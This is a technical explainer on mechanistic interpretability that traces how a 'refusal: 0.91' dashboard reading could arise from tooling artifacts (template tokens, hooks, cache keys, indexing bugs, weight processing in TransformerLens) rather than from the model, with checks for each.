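# Telling a real signal inside a neural network from an artifact of the tools used to inspect it

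## How a label gets from a network to the researcher's screen

A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine those steps. A language model is a neural network whose inputs and outputs represent text. Developers design the training but do not choose what the network learns, so anyone who wants to know how a model arrives at an answer has to study the numbers it computes between input and output. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

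Researchers rarely look at a network's raw numbers. They look at what software makes from them, such as a coloured word or a score with a name beside it. People remember and quote the name, which can come from several places other than the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that every inference about a mechanism depends on how somebody measured it.

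In this invented example, a company monitors its chat model with a dashboard. A user who has lost a key asks how to open the lock on a shed. Beside the last token of the prompt, the dashboard shows "refusal: 0.91" and notes that the reading comes from layer 14. An engineer who sees this will probably conclude that the model is heading for a refusal. Nine steps lie between the user's text and the display, and at each one the label could arise for a reason other than a coming refusal.

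### From the text to layer 14

The process starts with the text the model reads, only part of which the user wrote. Chat software wraps each message in a template of special markers, which can strongly affect the model's response. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gave three open chat models harmful requests without the markers that normally follow the user's message. Llama 3's refusal rate fell from 96.0 to 58.9 percent, and Llama 2's from 100 to 85.3 percent. The dashboard takes its reading at the last marker in the prompt, which is the same in every conversation. If that marker alone produces the 0.91, any other request, such as one for a soup recipe, will also get 0.91.

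A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an integer from a fixed table. Later, the dashboard has to display each score beside its token. If it counts positions differently from the tokenizer, perhaps because of filler tokens that pad short prompts, it will show the 0.91 beside the wrong token.

Next comes the forward pass, one run of the network from input to output. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer first turns each integer into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory. Each layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a part known as the MLP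 transforms each token's vector on its own. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, slightly simplified:

h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token, and h(t, l) is the activation of token t after layer l. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and uses these scores to choose the next token. The network computes all of these numbers itself, but that guarantees little about the label, because the dashboard would also score layer 14 activations from a copy of the network with random weights.

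To read a network's activations, a programmer attaches a hook, a piece of code that copies or changes the activation at one point in the network. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) gives a short example for Llama 3.1 8B that runs two prompts side by side, one about the city of the Colosseum and one about the city of the Louvre. At one layer, a hook copies the activation of a single token from the Colosseum prompt into the Louvre prompt, and the model's prediction for the Louvre changes from "Paris" to "Rome". Because hooks can change activations, they can also create the signal a researcher later detects. Suppose last week's experiment left behind a hook that adds a "refusal" vector at layer 10. The dashboard will then correctly show refusal at layer 14, but the signal will come from the leftover hook rather than from the model's own response to the prompt.

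The copied activation goes into an activation cache, a dictionary that stores each vector under a text key. In TransformerLens, an open-source library created by Neel Nanda, the first keys are "hook_embed", "hook_pos_embed" and "blocks.0.hook_resid_pre". People chose those strings. GPT-2's layers are under "transformer.h" and LLaMA's are under "model.layers", and *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a library that uses a hand-written dictionary to rename both to "layers" without changing the networks. A programmer can likewise store any vector under "refusal", or leave the previous prompt's vector there. Even "layer 14" depends on a convention, since it refers to the fifteenth layer in code that counts from zero.

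### From layer 14 to the word "refusal"

Software usually rescales the vector before anything reads it. TransformerLens used to adjust a model's weights on loading by default, folding one of the network's own rescaling operations into them. Its current version keeps the published weights, so the same model can produce different numbers under the two settings. A readout fitted under one setting will be on the wrong scale under the other. The dashboard may also rescale the scores. If it divides each score by the largest in the prompt, one token in every prompt will show 1.00 regardless of what the model did.

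Then comes the readout, the procedure that turns an activation into a score or a word. Three kinds dominate.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out, it needs a labelling function: somebody has to decide which training texts count as refusal. A common form computes

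score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the activation and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A score of 0.91 means that w·h + b is about 2.31. Now take a useless probe whose w is all zeros and whose b is 2.31. It prints 0.91 for every token of every text ever written.

The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the model's own last steps directly to an activation from the middle of the network. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) includes a worked example with a tiny model and the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". The token " road" starts at rank 4,442 out of 50,257 tokens. It reaches rank 78 before the seventh layer, drops back to 387 before the eighth, and ends at rank 6. The lens always ranks the whole vocabulary, so some word comes first at every layer, even if the layer holds nothing that resembles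 a word. For our dashboard, a programmer would also have had to decide which words (such as "Sorry" and "cannot") count as "refusal".

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each of its units is called a latent. Many researchers prefer this word to "feature", which has too many meanings, as Sharkey and colleagues note. An SAE's latents depend on the text it was trained on. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat text had one.

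A "0.91" on the screen looks the same whether it is a classifier's probability, a share of the model's next-word probability, or the strength of a latent, which can exceed 1.

Label lookup supplies the word the researcher sees. A probe's label is the name the researcher gave the training category. A latent has only an index number, so a second language model usually writes its name. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the usual procedure: the language model receives texts on which the latent is active, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. The description's score is how well those predictions match the latent's actual activity. This procedure does not test how the latent affects the model's behaviour. The lookup can also go wrong if the file of names belongs to a different SAE.

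Finally, the display rounds the score, hides values below a threshold, and may show an old or default value when the readout fails.

### Numbers inside, names outside

Throughout this chain, the network holds weights and activations, which are numbers. It never holds the word "refusal" as a name for anything. Even the words a model writes come from a table outside it. The tiny model in the example above produces a score for token 2975, and the tokenizer's table turns 2975 into " road". Labels are stored in separate files, so shuffling them would not change any activation.

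The numbers alone also can't be used to determine which label is right. *Use and usability* (2026) observes that if correlation is enough for representation, one internal state can count as representing a wide variety of things. For example, an activation that correlates with refusing will also correlate with dangerous topics and with an apology in the next few words. Philosophers have looked for a stricter criterion based on how a system uses its internal states. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion by Harding, under which a system represents a property only if it uses the information its activations carry about that property to perform the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that, at least in some cases, an internal state's causal role captures its content well.

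As a working definition, a feature of the model is a property that the network's own computation represents and uses, meaning that the activations vary with the property and later computation depends on that variation. Sharkey and colleagues warn that "feature" has no satisfying formal definition yet, and "uses" is especially open to dispute. The working definition of an artifact is a signal that the inspection tools or the analysis would produce without the claimed feature. Whether a signal is an artifact therefore depends on the claim. For example, a score that actually tracks the harmfulness of requests is decent evidence for a claim about harmfulness but an artifact if the claim is about refusal.

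### Five explanations of one display

| Explanation of "refusal: 0.91" | Observation that separates it from the next |
|---|---|
| The logging code wrote it | The label stays when somebody disconnects the model or deletes the readout |
| The readout yields it from any activations | The score is as high on activations that cannot contain refusal, such as those of an untrained network |
| The number is real but the name is wrong | On prompts where refusal and a rival property come apart, the score follows the rival |
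| The information is present but unused | Changing it inside the activation leaves the output as it was |
| The model computes and uses it | The output changes, and in the way the name predicts |

The checks are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. The order is not strict, because the model may or may not use a number that has the wrong label.

Readouts are known to sometimes find signals where none exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It reports that probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks.

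The best example of a real measurement with the wrong label concerns refusal. Earlier researchers had extracted a "refusal direction" from activations at the end of the prompt, and often assumed that it also represented the harmfulness of the request. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate direction for each. They obtained the refusal direction by subtracting the average activation of accepted prompts from that of refused prompts at the last template marker. For the harmfulness direction, they subtracted the average for harmless prompts from that for harmful ones at the last token of the user's own text. The two directions looked alike when added to harmless prompts, since either could make Llama 3 refuse, in up to 100 percent of cases for the refusal direction and 94 percent for the harmfulness direction.

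The researchers then appended a question to each prompt, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless prompts changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A dashboard that labels the refusal direction "harmful" is therefore wrong. Even "refusal" may be too strong a label, because "No" is a typical refusal word, and a direction that only made negative replies more likely would also leave the answer at "No".

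A network's activations can contain information that the network doesn't use. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, explains why with a simple example. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, although in all its data the pairs happen to lie on a complicated curve. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve, because it is a property of the data, but the model makes no use of it. The post calls such things features of the activations, as opposed to features of the model.

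Experiments have found cases where a probe can read information that the network does not seem to use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the objects' tokens, yet swapping those tokens' activations no longer affected the answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on trials where a language model had given the wrong answer, and the probe recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance. The second result is weaker evidence of non-use than it looks, because the right answer may have influenced the output but been outweighed by another answer. A probe cannot distinguish that from the model not using the right answer at all.

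If the engineer's interpretation is right, removing the signal from layer 14 should make the model more likely to answer the shed question, and adding it to the recipe request should produce a refusal. These results would show that the signal affects the output, but not what it does, because, as Hu and colleagues stress, the same effect can fit several accounts of a component's role. To test the name, the engineer still needs prompts for which refusal and the rival explanations predict different readings. A low reading is also inconclusive. In the counting models, swapping tokens in the middle layers changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count there, so "refusal: 0.05" would not prove that layer 14 has no part in refusing.

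## Tracing the label through the code

The easiest explanation of "refusal: 0.91" to test is that the logging code wrote it. The engineer needs only the source code and a few short runs, and doesn't yet have to know what refusal looks like inside a network. The engineer looks for the line that wrote the name, then the tensor that the name refers to. A tensor is a block of numbers with any number of dimensions. When a model processes several prompts at once, each layer produces one tensor with three indices: the prompt, the token, and the coordinate within that token's activation.

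### Who wrote the name

A text search for "refusal" is the obvious start, but it will often return too many matches, because the word could be a training category for a probe, an entry in a file of latent names, a key in the activation cache, or a column heading on the screen.

Even keys that look like part of the model are a programmer's choice. Hugging Face's *model output tracing* explains how activations are collected in Transformers, the open-source library it maintains and many researchers use to load open models. A programmer who adds a new model writes a dictionary that maps keys such as "hidden_states" and "attentions" to classes of module. A module is a component of the network as the code defines it, such as a layer. During a run, hooks copy what every module of a listed class returns, and the library stores the copies under the matching key. If the programmer maps "hidden_states"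 to the wrong class, the library will store vectors from the wrong place under that key.

The renaming dictionary in Dumas's library, nnterp, covers other modules as well as layers. For GPT-2, it also renames "attn" to "self_attn" and "transformer.ln_f" to "ln_final", and the old names still work. For a model with unfamiliar names, users write their own mapping, for instance declaring that "custom_ffn" is the MLP, and a mistake in that mapping gives the wrong module a standard name.

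The engineer can find out which string reaches the screen by renaming one, for example by changing the cache key from "refusal" to "zebra", and running the program again. If the display shows "zebra: 0.91", that key supplied the name, and the number doesn't depend on it. If the display still shows "refusal", the name comes from somewhere else, or the page is showing saved results. An error about a missing key is also useful because it identifies the code that looks up the value. A change in the number would be more worrying, because it would mean that some calculation takes the name as an input. This could happen if a program pasted the name into a prompt for a second language model.

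For a dashboard with thousands of latents, the engineer instead shuffles the names in the label table and reloads the page. The names should move, and each number should stay with its index. If a name doesn't move, it comes from another table. If the numbers move too, the code is using names to look them up, and two latents that share a name may overwrite each other's values. Neither test checks whether "refusal" is a good description, since the display works equally well with "zebra".

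### Where the key leads

A correctly spelled key can still return different quantities in different models. TransformerLens has a compatibility mode that registers hook names from its older interface as aliases in its newer one. In most models, the alias "blocks.3.hook_attn_in" gives the residual stream just before the block normalizes it and passes it to attention. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* lists OLMo 2 and BERT-style models as exceptions. These models normalize at a different place in the block, and the same alias gives the residual stream after attention.

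Suppose a researcher uses this alias to compare where a refusal signal first appears in GPT-2 and OLMo 2. The GPT-2 vector doesn't yet contain the block's attention output, but the OLMo 2 vector does. If attention in block 3 creates the signal in both models, the signal will seem to appear one block earlier in OLMo 2, only because the alias refers to a different point in the block in each model.

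Some other exceptions do less harm because they are easier to notice. DeepSeek V2, V3 and R1 compress part of their attention computation, so TransformerLens doesn't offer separate aliases for the inputs to queries, keys and values. Code that uses one of these aliases will normally stop with an error. A mistake with Gemma models would be harder to spot. Gemma's embedding module already rescales its output, so a programmer who adds a conversion to that hook would rescale the numbers twice.

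Hooks can also fail to run. Hugging Face's dictionary has to name the exact class that the model uses. If somebody replaces a layer with a custom version and builds the model by hand, the dictionary may still point to the old class, and the hooks will never run. A dashboard that keeps the last stored value would then go on showing a plausible number. The library's standard loading function avoids this problem by updating the dictionary automatically.

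An engineer can test the label directly by putting a marker in the tensor. In a throwaway run, the engineer replaces one token's layer 14 activation with an unmistakable pattern, such as 1, 2, 3, 4 repeated to the end of the vector, and then prints what the cache holds under "refusal". Small whole numbers work best because many models use 16-bit formats, which round large numbers (in bfloat16, 12,345 becomes 12,352).

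If the pattern appears unchanged at the expected token, the key retrieves the right activation. If it appears at the neighbouring token, the positions are off by one. If other numbers have been added to it, the hook is probably reading a later layer, because each layer adds to the residual stream. A rescaled pattern suggests that there is a normalization between the marker and the hook. If the pattern doesn't appear at all, the hook copied the activation before the pattern was inserted, or the cache holds a result from another run.

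When the marker doesn't arrive, a complete log of the run helps the engineer find where the numbers came from. Hugging Face's *Model debugging toolboxes* describes a tool that follows every module call in a forward pass and writes a slice of each input and output to a nested file. The engineer can search that file for the numbers in the cache.

### Eight prompts and output[0]

Code can use a key to find the right module and still take the wrong part of the module's output. Dumas gives an example that affected research. Before version 4.54 of Transformers, a Llama or Qwen layer returned a tuple (a fixed list of Python objects) whose first item was the activation tensor. Since that version, these layers have returned the tensor itself.

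Researchers had long written output[0] to take the tensor out of the tuple. On a tensor, the same expression selects the first prompt instead. For example, a researcher might want to add a steering vector v to the activations for a batch of 8 prompts with 12 tokens each, in a model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates.

| Code | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| output | A tuple that contains an 8 × 12 × 4,096 tensor | An 8 × 12 × 4,096 tensor |
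| output[0] | The whole tensor, with all 8 prompts | A 12 × 4,096 slice, the first prompt only |
| output[0][:] += v | Adds v to every token of all 8 prompts | Adds v to the 12 tokens of the first prompt |
| output[0].mean(dim=0) | Averages over prompts, giving 12 vectors | Averages over the first prompt's tokens, giving 1 vector |

The addition raises no error because PyTorch, the underlying software, uses broadcasting, which repeats a vector of 4,096 numbers as needed to fit any tensor whose last dimension is 4,096. Both tensors qualify, so the program finishes and prints a result.

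Suppose v reliably makes the model refuse harmless requests. The model would refuse all 8 prompts under the old code but only 1 of 8 under the new code, and the researcher would probably conclude that the vector is weak. A trial with a single prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, because both versions give the same result on the first prompt.

Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments but doesn't name any, so it's hard to say how many published results it affected. Hugging Face's release notes, *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, list six breaking changes, and the new return type isn't among them. The notes do mention a refactoring of how the library handles requests for attention weights and hidden states, which may have introduced the change.

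NNsight, the library on which Dumas built nnterp, has a similar ambiguity. In *Batch Dimension Inconsistency Between Local and Remote Execution* on GitHub, davidbau reports that the same code returned tensors with a prompt dimension when the model ran locally but without one when it ran on a remote server. The index [0] would therefore select the first prompt locally and the first token on the server.

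A simple check catches most of these faults. The researcher fills the batch with 8 copies of one prompt, adds v, and compares the 8 outputs. They should be identical apart from rounding. If the first differs from the other seven, the code added v only for the first prompt. If all 8 match the output without v, either the change never reached the model or v has no effect on this prompt. The researcher can usually find out which by repeating the check with a very large v.

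### What nnterp checks at loading

nnterp removes the ambiguity with accessors such as layers_output[5], which always give the tensor, whatever the layer returns. It also runs four checks when it loads a model. They confirm that module outputs have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities sum to 1, that interventions affect the output, and that skipping layers preserves causality (presumably meaning that it changes only what the model computes afterwards). According to Dumas, this validation caught the 4.54 change on the first day.

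Dumas describes these as sanity checks rather than guarantees of correctness, and notes that subtle bugs may remain in the attention hooks or in how modules are identified. For example, the residual stream has the same shape at every layer, so a hook attached one layer too late passes the shape check. Changing the activation at the wrong layer still affects the output, and attention probabilities sum to 1 in every layer, so checks of these properties can also miss the error. In nnterp's online documentation, Dumas describes a model that loads successfully as "probably working correctly", which seems about right.

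The protection also depends on how people use the library. nnterp's *Documentation* shows that a single setting turns off the renaming checks, and that the library tests attention probabilities only for users who ask for access to them. Code that bypasses the accessors also loses the protection they provide. Dumas's *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers* lists a helper for NNsight's own cache as a planned improvement, because that cache still returns raw tuples. A researcher who loads a model through nnterp but stores activations through NNsight's cache therefore still has to work out what [0] means.

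### The extra entry and the jump at the last layer

Many researchers ask Transformers for "hidden_states" instead of writing hooks, and receive a list of activations for the whole network. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* (version 5.10.2) defines the list as the output of the embeddings followed by the output of each layer. Index 0 therefore holds each token's vector before any layer has run, and GPT-2, which has 12 layers, returns 13 entries.

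This adds a second way to miscount layers. hidden_states[14] is the output of the fourteenth layer, which is layer 13 when counting from zero. If somebody trained the refusal probe on hidden_states[14] and the dashboard applies it to the output of layer 14, every score is computed one layer too late. The scores may still look reasonable, because activations at neighbouring layers tend to be similar.

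The last entry of hidden_states is less predictable. Most language models normalize the residual stream once more after the last layer, before they compute logits. In many models, the last entry has already gone through this normalization and the others haven't. A user asked about this for GPT-2 in *Last layer hidden state*, a question on Hugging Face's forum. The current documentation gives no rule for all models, only a warning that the last entry doesn't always equal last_hidden_state, a separate output, because some models normalize or further process the last hidden state when they return it.

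A mixed list like this can create a sudden change at the last layer. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, and the normalization gives every vector a length of about √768, or 27.7, before applying its learned weights. A chart of vector lengths could therefore fall from, say, 300 to about 28 at the last entry even if no layer did anything unusual.

The direction can change too, because the normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. For example, Llama's type of normalization divides the two-coordinate activation (10, 10) by its root mean square, which is 10, to get (1, 1). Multiplying by learned weights of 2 and 0.5 then gives (2, 0.5), which points about 31 degrees away from the original.

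Some researchers have treated a final jump as a property of the models. In *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026) started from reports that the hidden state's angle barely changes in the middle layers of many recent models but changes disproportionately "in or around the final Transformer layer". They defined a measure of the jump's strength and found that the jump occurs in many open-weight models and grows during pretraining. Llama-based models of three sizes that they trained with a penalty on the jump did better on tasks than the baseline.

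The abstract doesn't specify whether they measured the last vector before or after the final normalization. The growth during pretraining doesn't settle this, because the model also learns the normalization's weights during pretraining. The better task performance is some evidence that the jump is more than an artifact of the normalization, but a penalty could also have worked by changing those weights.

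A researcher can quickly check whether a particular model's last hidden_states entry includes the final normalization by attaching a hook to the last layer, copying its output, and comparing the copy with that entry. If the two are equal, the entry comes from before the normalization, and a jump in the chart reflects something the last layer did. If they differ, and applying the model's final normalization to the copy reproduces the entry, redrawing the chart with the copy as its last point will show how much of the jump comes from the layer.

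### Stored tensors that change later

A stored activation can change between the time a hook saves it and the time a dashboard displays it. In PyTorch, putting a tensor in a dictionary stores a reference to the tensor, not a copy. Suppose a hook stores the output of layer 10 under "before", and a steering experiment then adds a vector to that same tensor in place. The entry "before" now contains the steered activation. A researcher who subtracts "before" from "after" will get zero and may conclude that the steering did nothing. This example is hypothetical, but the code that causes the error is short and looks correct.

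To test for it, the engineer records the sum of the tensor's numbers when it is stored and computes the sum again after the run. If the sum has changed, something overwrote the tensor. An overwrite is very unlikely if the sums match, though the test would miss an in-place change that preserved the sum. Storing a separate copy with PyTorch's clone function prevents the problem.

According to the TransformerLens documentation, switching on the library's compatibility mode normally changes the model's loaded weights in place. Undoing this requires reloading the model, and switching the mode on again repeats part of the processing. If someone runs notebook cells out of order, the variable "model" can therefore refer to different weights at different points in a session.

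### Which token the score belongs to

Many models expect a special start token before the text, and software often adds it without showing it. TransformerLens' *Releases* records that version 2.11.0 turned this off by default for Qwen models. A script that relies on the default can therefore add a start token for one model but not another.

Suppose the text is "open the shed lock", with one token per word. With a start token, the model computes five activations. If the dashboard gets its list of words from a tokenizer call that adds no start token, it has only four words to match with them. It will print the start token's activation beside "open" and the activation for "shed" beside "lock", and it will drop the activation for "lock".

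Padding can cause a similar error. nnterp has a property that returns the model's probabilities for the next token and, according to its documentation, assumes padding on the left. With padding on the right, the last position of a short prompt holds filler, and a prediction made there is of little use for studying the prompt.

Names for output words need the same care, because a word may consist of several tokens. nnterp lets researchers track the probability of a word such as "Lyon" by tracking its possible first tokens. In Dumas's example, these could be "Lyo" with a space before it and "Ly" without one. A model about to write "Lydia" could therefore add to the score for "Lyon". A dashboard that measures refusal by the probability of "Sorry" or "cannot" may have the same problem if the tokenizer splits these words.

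The *fall update* from Neuronpedia, a public website with dashboards for SAE latents, shows one way to display the tokens that a chat template adds. For gpt-oss-20b, the site added a switch between the raw tokens and a formatted view that turns special tokens into a role and content. The formatted view is easier to read, but the raw view is the one to use for finding which token has the score.

A researcher can also mistake the template for the model's reply. Hugging Face's example for the LFM2 models applies a chat template, generates a reply and prints output[0] with the special tokens included. output[0] is the first text in the batch, and for models of this kind it begins with the prompt, so the printout contains the template and the user's message as well as the reply. That is fine in a demonstration. But if a logging script saves the same string as "response", and the prompt includes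 the instruction "refuse dangerous requests", a keyword search for "refuse" will count every conversation as a refusal. No published result is known to rest on this mistake. The fix is to count the prompt's tokens and cut that many from the start of the output before saving the reply.

The engineer can see all of these faults by printing the exact tokens. The printout should list each token's position, ID, text and score, unformatted and with spaces visible. It should use the same list of integers that went into the model, because running the tokenizer again may use different settings. If the printout has a token that the display lacks, the scores have probably shifted. If the 0.91 is on a template marker, the label "lock" beside it is wrong, and the engineer should check the marker's score after other requests. If the score is on the expected word, the position is right, and any remaining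 doubt is about what the score measures.

### Answers that leak into the input

Researchers who test a refusal readout usually have a file of prompts with the right answers. One record might contain the prompt, the category "harmful" and the expected behaviour "refuse", often kept in one dictionary to make debugging easier. If a line of code converts the whole dictionary to text and passes it to the model, the input will contain the word "refuse" along with the request. The activations will then contain information about refusal, and a probe may find it with high accuracy. That information would really be in the activations, but it would come from the recorded answer. A file name such as "harmful_017.txt" in the input could have the same effect. This too is a possible fault, not a documented case.

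Correct answers can affect what a program reads from a model. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation, the user passes the correct label together with the text, and the library calculates a loss, a number that measures how far the model's prediction is from that label. The output skips empty items when read as a tuple, so its first item is the loss if the user supplies a label and the logits otherwise. A program that saves the first item as the model's "score" would save a number calculated from the right answer whenever the user supplies a label.

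To test for a leak, the engineer deletes every field except the prompt before the program builds the input. If the 0.91 stays the same, the reading didn't depend on the metadata. If it falls, the metadata probably contributed, although deleting text also shortens the input, which alone can change the activations a little. If the program crashes, some code uses a deleted field. That may be legitimate, since the program needs the right answers to calculate accuracy once the scores exist, but it shouldn't use them to produce the scores.

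A stronger version of the test keeps the metadata but makes it false. The engineer marks the question about the shed lock "refuse" in one run and "answer" in the next, and changes nothing else. If the score changes with the mark, it comes at least partly from the metadata. Printing the tokens can't replace this test, because a program can also pass the mark directly to the readout without putting it in the text the model receives.

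## Comparing runs with and without the inspection tool

Suppose the engineer has traced "refusal: 0.91" to an activation that was in the network at layer 14. The tool that copied the activation may also have changed it, so the engineer needs to know whether the network computes the same numbers without the tool. A parity test checks this by running the same text through the model with and without the tool and comparing the results.

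Both runs need the same weights, token IDs and numerical precision. The engineer compares the logits first, because a plain model returns them without any hooks. If the logits differ, the engineer compares activations layer by layer, starting from the embeddings, to find the first layer where they differ. The fault is usually there, since the difference carries into every later layer.

If a leftover hook adds a "refusal" vector at layer 10, the runs with and without the tool will match through layer 9 and differ from layer 10 on. Subtracting one run's layer 10 activations from the other's will give the same vector for every token of every prompt, which strongly suggests that a hook is adding a fixed vector.

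Matching outputs with and without the tool are only limited evidence that the tool works correctly. A hook that copies the wrong tensor leaves the outputs unchanged, as does a readout that prints 0.91 for everything, so both would pass this comparison. A mismatch doesn't always mean the tool is faulty, because some tools change a model's numbers on purpose, and rounding can change them slightly even without a tool.

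### Folding LayerNorm into the next matrix

TransformerLens can rewrite a model's weights to make its activations easier to analyse. Most of the rewriting concerns LayerNorm, the normalization that GPT-2 and many other transformers apply whenever a component reads from the residual stream:

LN(x) = w ⊙ n(x) + b, where n(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε)

Here mean(x) and var(x) are the mean and variance of the activation's coordinates, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training sets the scale w and the bias b, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

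A matrix W and a constant B always follow, so the next component computes

LN(x)W + B = n(x)(diag(w)W) + (bW + B)

The right-hand side has the same form as the left, with a new matrix and a new constant. TransformerLens can therefore store W′ = diag(w)W, which is W with each row multiplied by the matching entry of w, and B′ = bW + B. LayerNorm then only has to compute n(x). For example, take n(x) = (1, −1), w = (2, 0.5), b = (0, 1), B = 0, and a W with the single column (1, 4). Without folding, LayerNorm outputs (2, 0.5), and multiplying by W gives 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. With folding, W′ has the single column (2, 2) and B′ is 4, so the result is 1 × 2 − 1 × 2 + 4 = 4.

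The next component receives the same input as before, but a hook between the normalization and the matrix returns (1, −1) instead of (2, 0.5).

### Centering the residual stream

The library also removes the mean from everything that the model writes to the residual stream. LayerNorm ignores that mean, and the proof is short. Subtract any constant c from every coordinate of x. The mean falls by c as well, so

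(x − c) − (mean(x) − c) = x − mean(x)

The variance depends only on these differences, so it doesn't change, and neither does n(x).

The vector x = (3, 1, 1, 3) has a mean of 2, so centering it gives (1, −1, −1, 1). This reduces its norm (length) from √20, about 4.47, to 2. Both vectors have a variance of 1, and LayerNorm turns both into (1, −1, −1, 1), ignoring ε. Every later component therefore receives the same input, and the model's output stays the same.

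TransformerLens makes this change in the weights. It subtracts the mean from each vector that the embeddings, attention and MLPs can write, so the sum of these vectors also has a mean of zero. A chart of activation lengths will look different afterwards. In the example, the discarded part (2, 2, 2, 2) has a length of 4 and does not affect any component that reads through LayerNorm. For a model with LayerNorm, the centered length is probably more informative.

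Centering the residual stream changes what a model computes if the model uses RMSNorm, the normalization in Llama and many newer models, because RMSNorm divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean first. It turns (3, 1, 1, 3) into about (1.34, 0.45, 0.45, 1.34), but leaves the centered version, (1, −1, −1, 1), unchanged. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* allows folding for RMSNorm, since its scale can move into the next matrix as LayerNorm's can, with instructions to switch off two options. One folds the bias, which RMSNorm doesn't have. The other centers the matrix after folding, which is safe only when the incoming vector has a mean of zero. A researcher can also check for centering by computing the mean of a few residual stream activations. If it is zero for every token in a Llama model, something has probably centered the stream by mistake.

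### Why the logits differ from Hugging Face's

TransformerLens' documentation warns that after processing, a model's "logits will not match HF", meaning the logits from Hugging Face's version of the model. It attributes the mismatch to folding, even though it also describes folding as "mathematically equivalent". In exact arithmetic, the mismatch comes from a different step, which centers the output matrix.

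That step subtracts the average logit from every logit at a position. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, isn't affected, because subtracting c from every logit divides each exponential by the same number:

e^(zᵢ − c) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ − c) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The first token has a probability of about 0.867 both times. Processing shifts the logits by a constant that differs between positions but is the same for every token in the vocabulary at a given position. A parity test on processed weights should therefore compare log-probabilities, or check that the logits at each position differ by a single constant. A dashboard that uses the raw logit of "Sorry" as its refusal score will show a different number after processing, even though the model is just as likely to write "Sorry".

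Another default step concerns attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Each head adds a constant, its value bias, to the information it moves between tokens. Attention probabilities sum to 1, so the bias contributes the same amount whatever the head attends to. The library moves these contributions into the layer's shared bias:

b_O′ = b_O + Σ b_V(h) W_O(h), summed over the heads h

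| Step | What changes | What stays the same, apart from rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Folding LayerNorm | The vector between the normalization and the next matrix | The next component's result |
| Centering what components write | The residual stream at every layer | Everything LayerNorm passes on |
| Centering the output matrix | All logits at a position, by one constant | Probabilities and differences between logits |
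| Folding value biases | The output of each head | The output of the whole attention layer |

An optional fifth step rewrites the matrices that produce queries and keys, the vectors whose comparison determines where a head attends. The step changes both vectors but not the result of comparing them. TransformerLens leaves it off by default because it is slow and matters only for some research.

### What changed in version 3.0

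Since version 3.0, the weight processing has been off by default, and users turn it on by calling enable_compatibility_mode(). Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, explains that the library changed its design because earlier versions rebuilt every architecture in the library's own code, and any difference from Hugging Face's version could introduce bugs. The new TransformerBridge runs the Hugging Face model itself and attaches hooks to it. The maintainers use a verification suite to run parity tests in advance, comparing the outputs for each of the 48 supported architectures with those of the underlying model.

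The new default is easier to check against Hugging Face, but it can silently change old analyses. If a researcher updates a notebook by replacing only the line that loads the model, a vector that was (1, −1, −1, 1) will now be (3, 1, 1, 3), and a threshold chosen for the old lengths will no longer fit. It is unclear whether the researcher will see an error. According to TransformerLens' migration guide, the old hook names still work on the new bridge, but according to the page on compatibility mode, they register only after the user switches that mode on.

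The call enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True) adds the old hook names without touching the weights. TransformerLens' own tests use GPT-2 in three forms (as loaded, with old hook names only, and with old hook names and processed weights), plus reference copies from the old implementation. Researchers can use the same approach to locate a fault by comparing log-probabilities with Hugging Face's:

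| With hook names only | With processed weights too | Likely source of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | Neither step |
| Match | Differ | Weight processing |
| Differ | Differ | The wrapper or its hooks |

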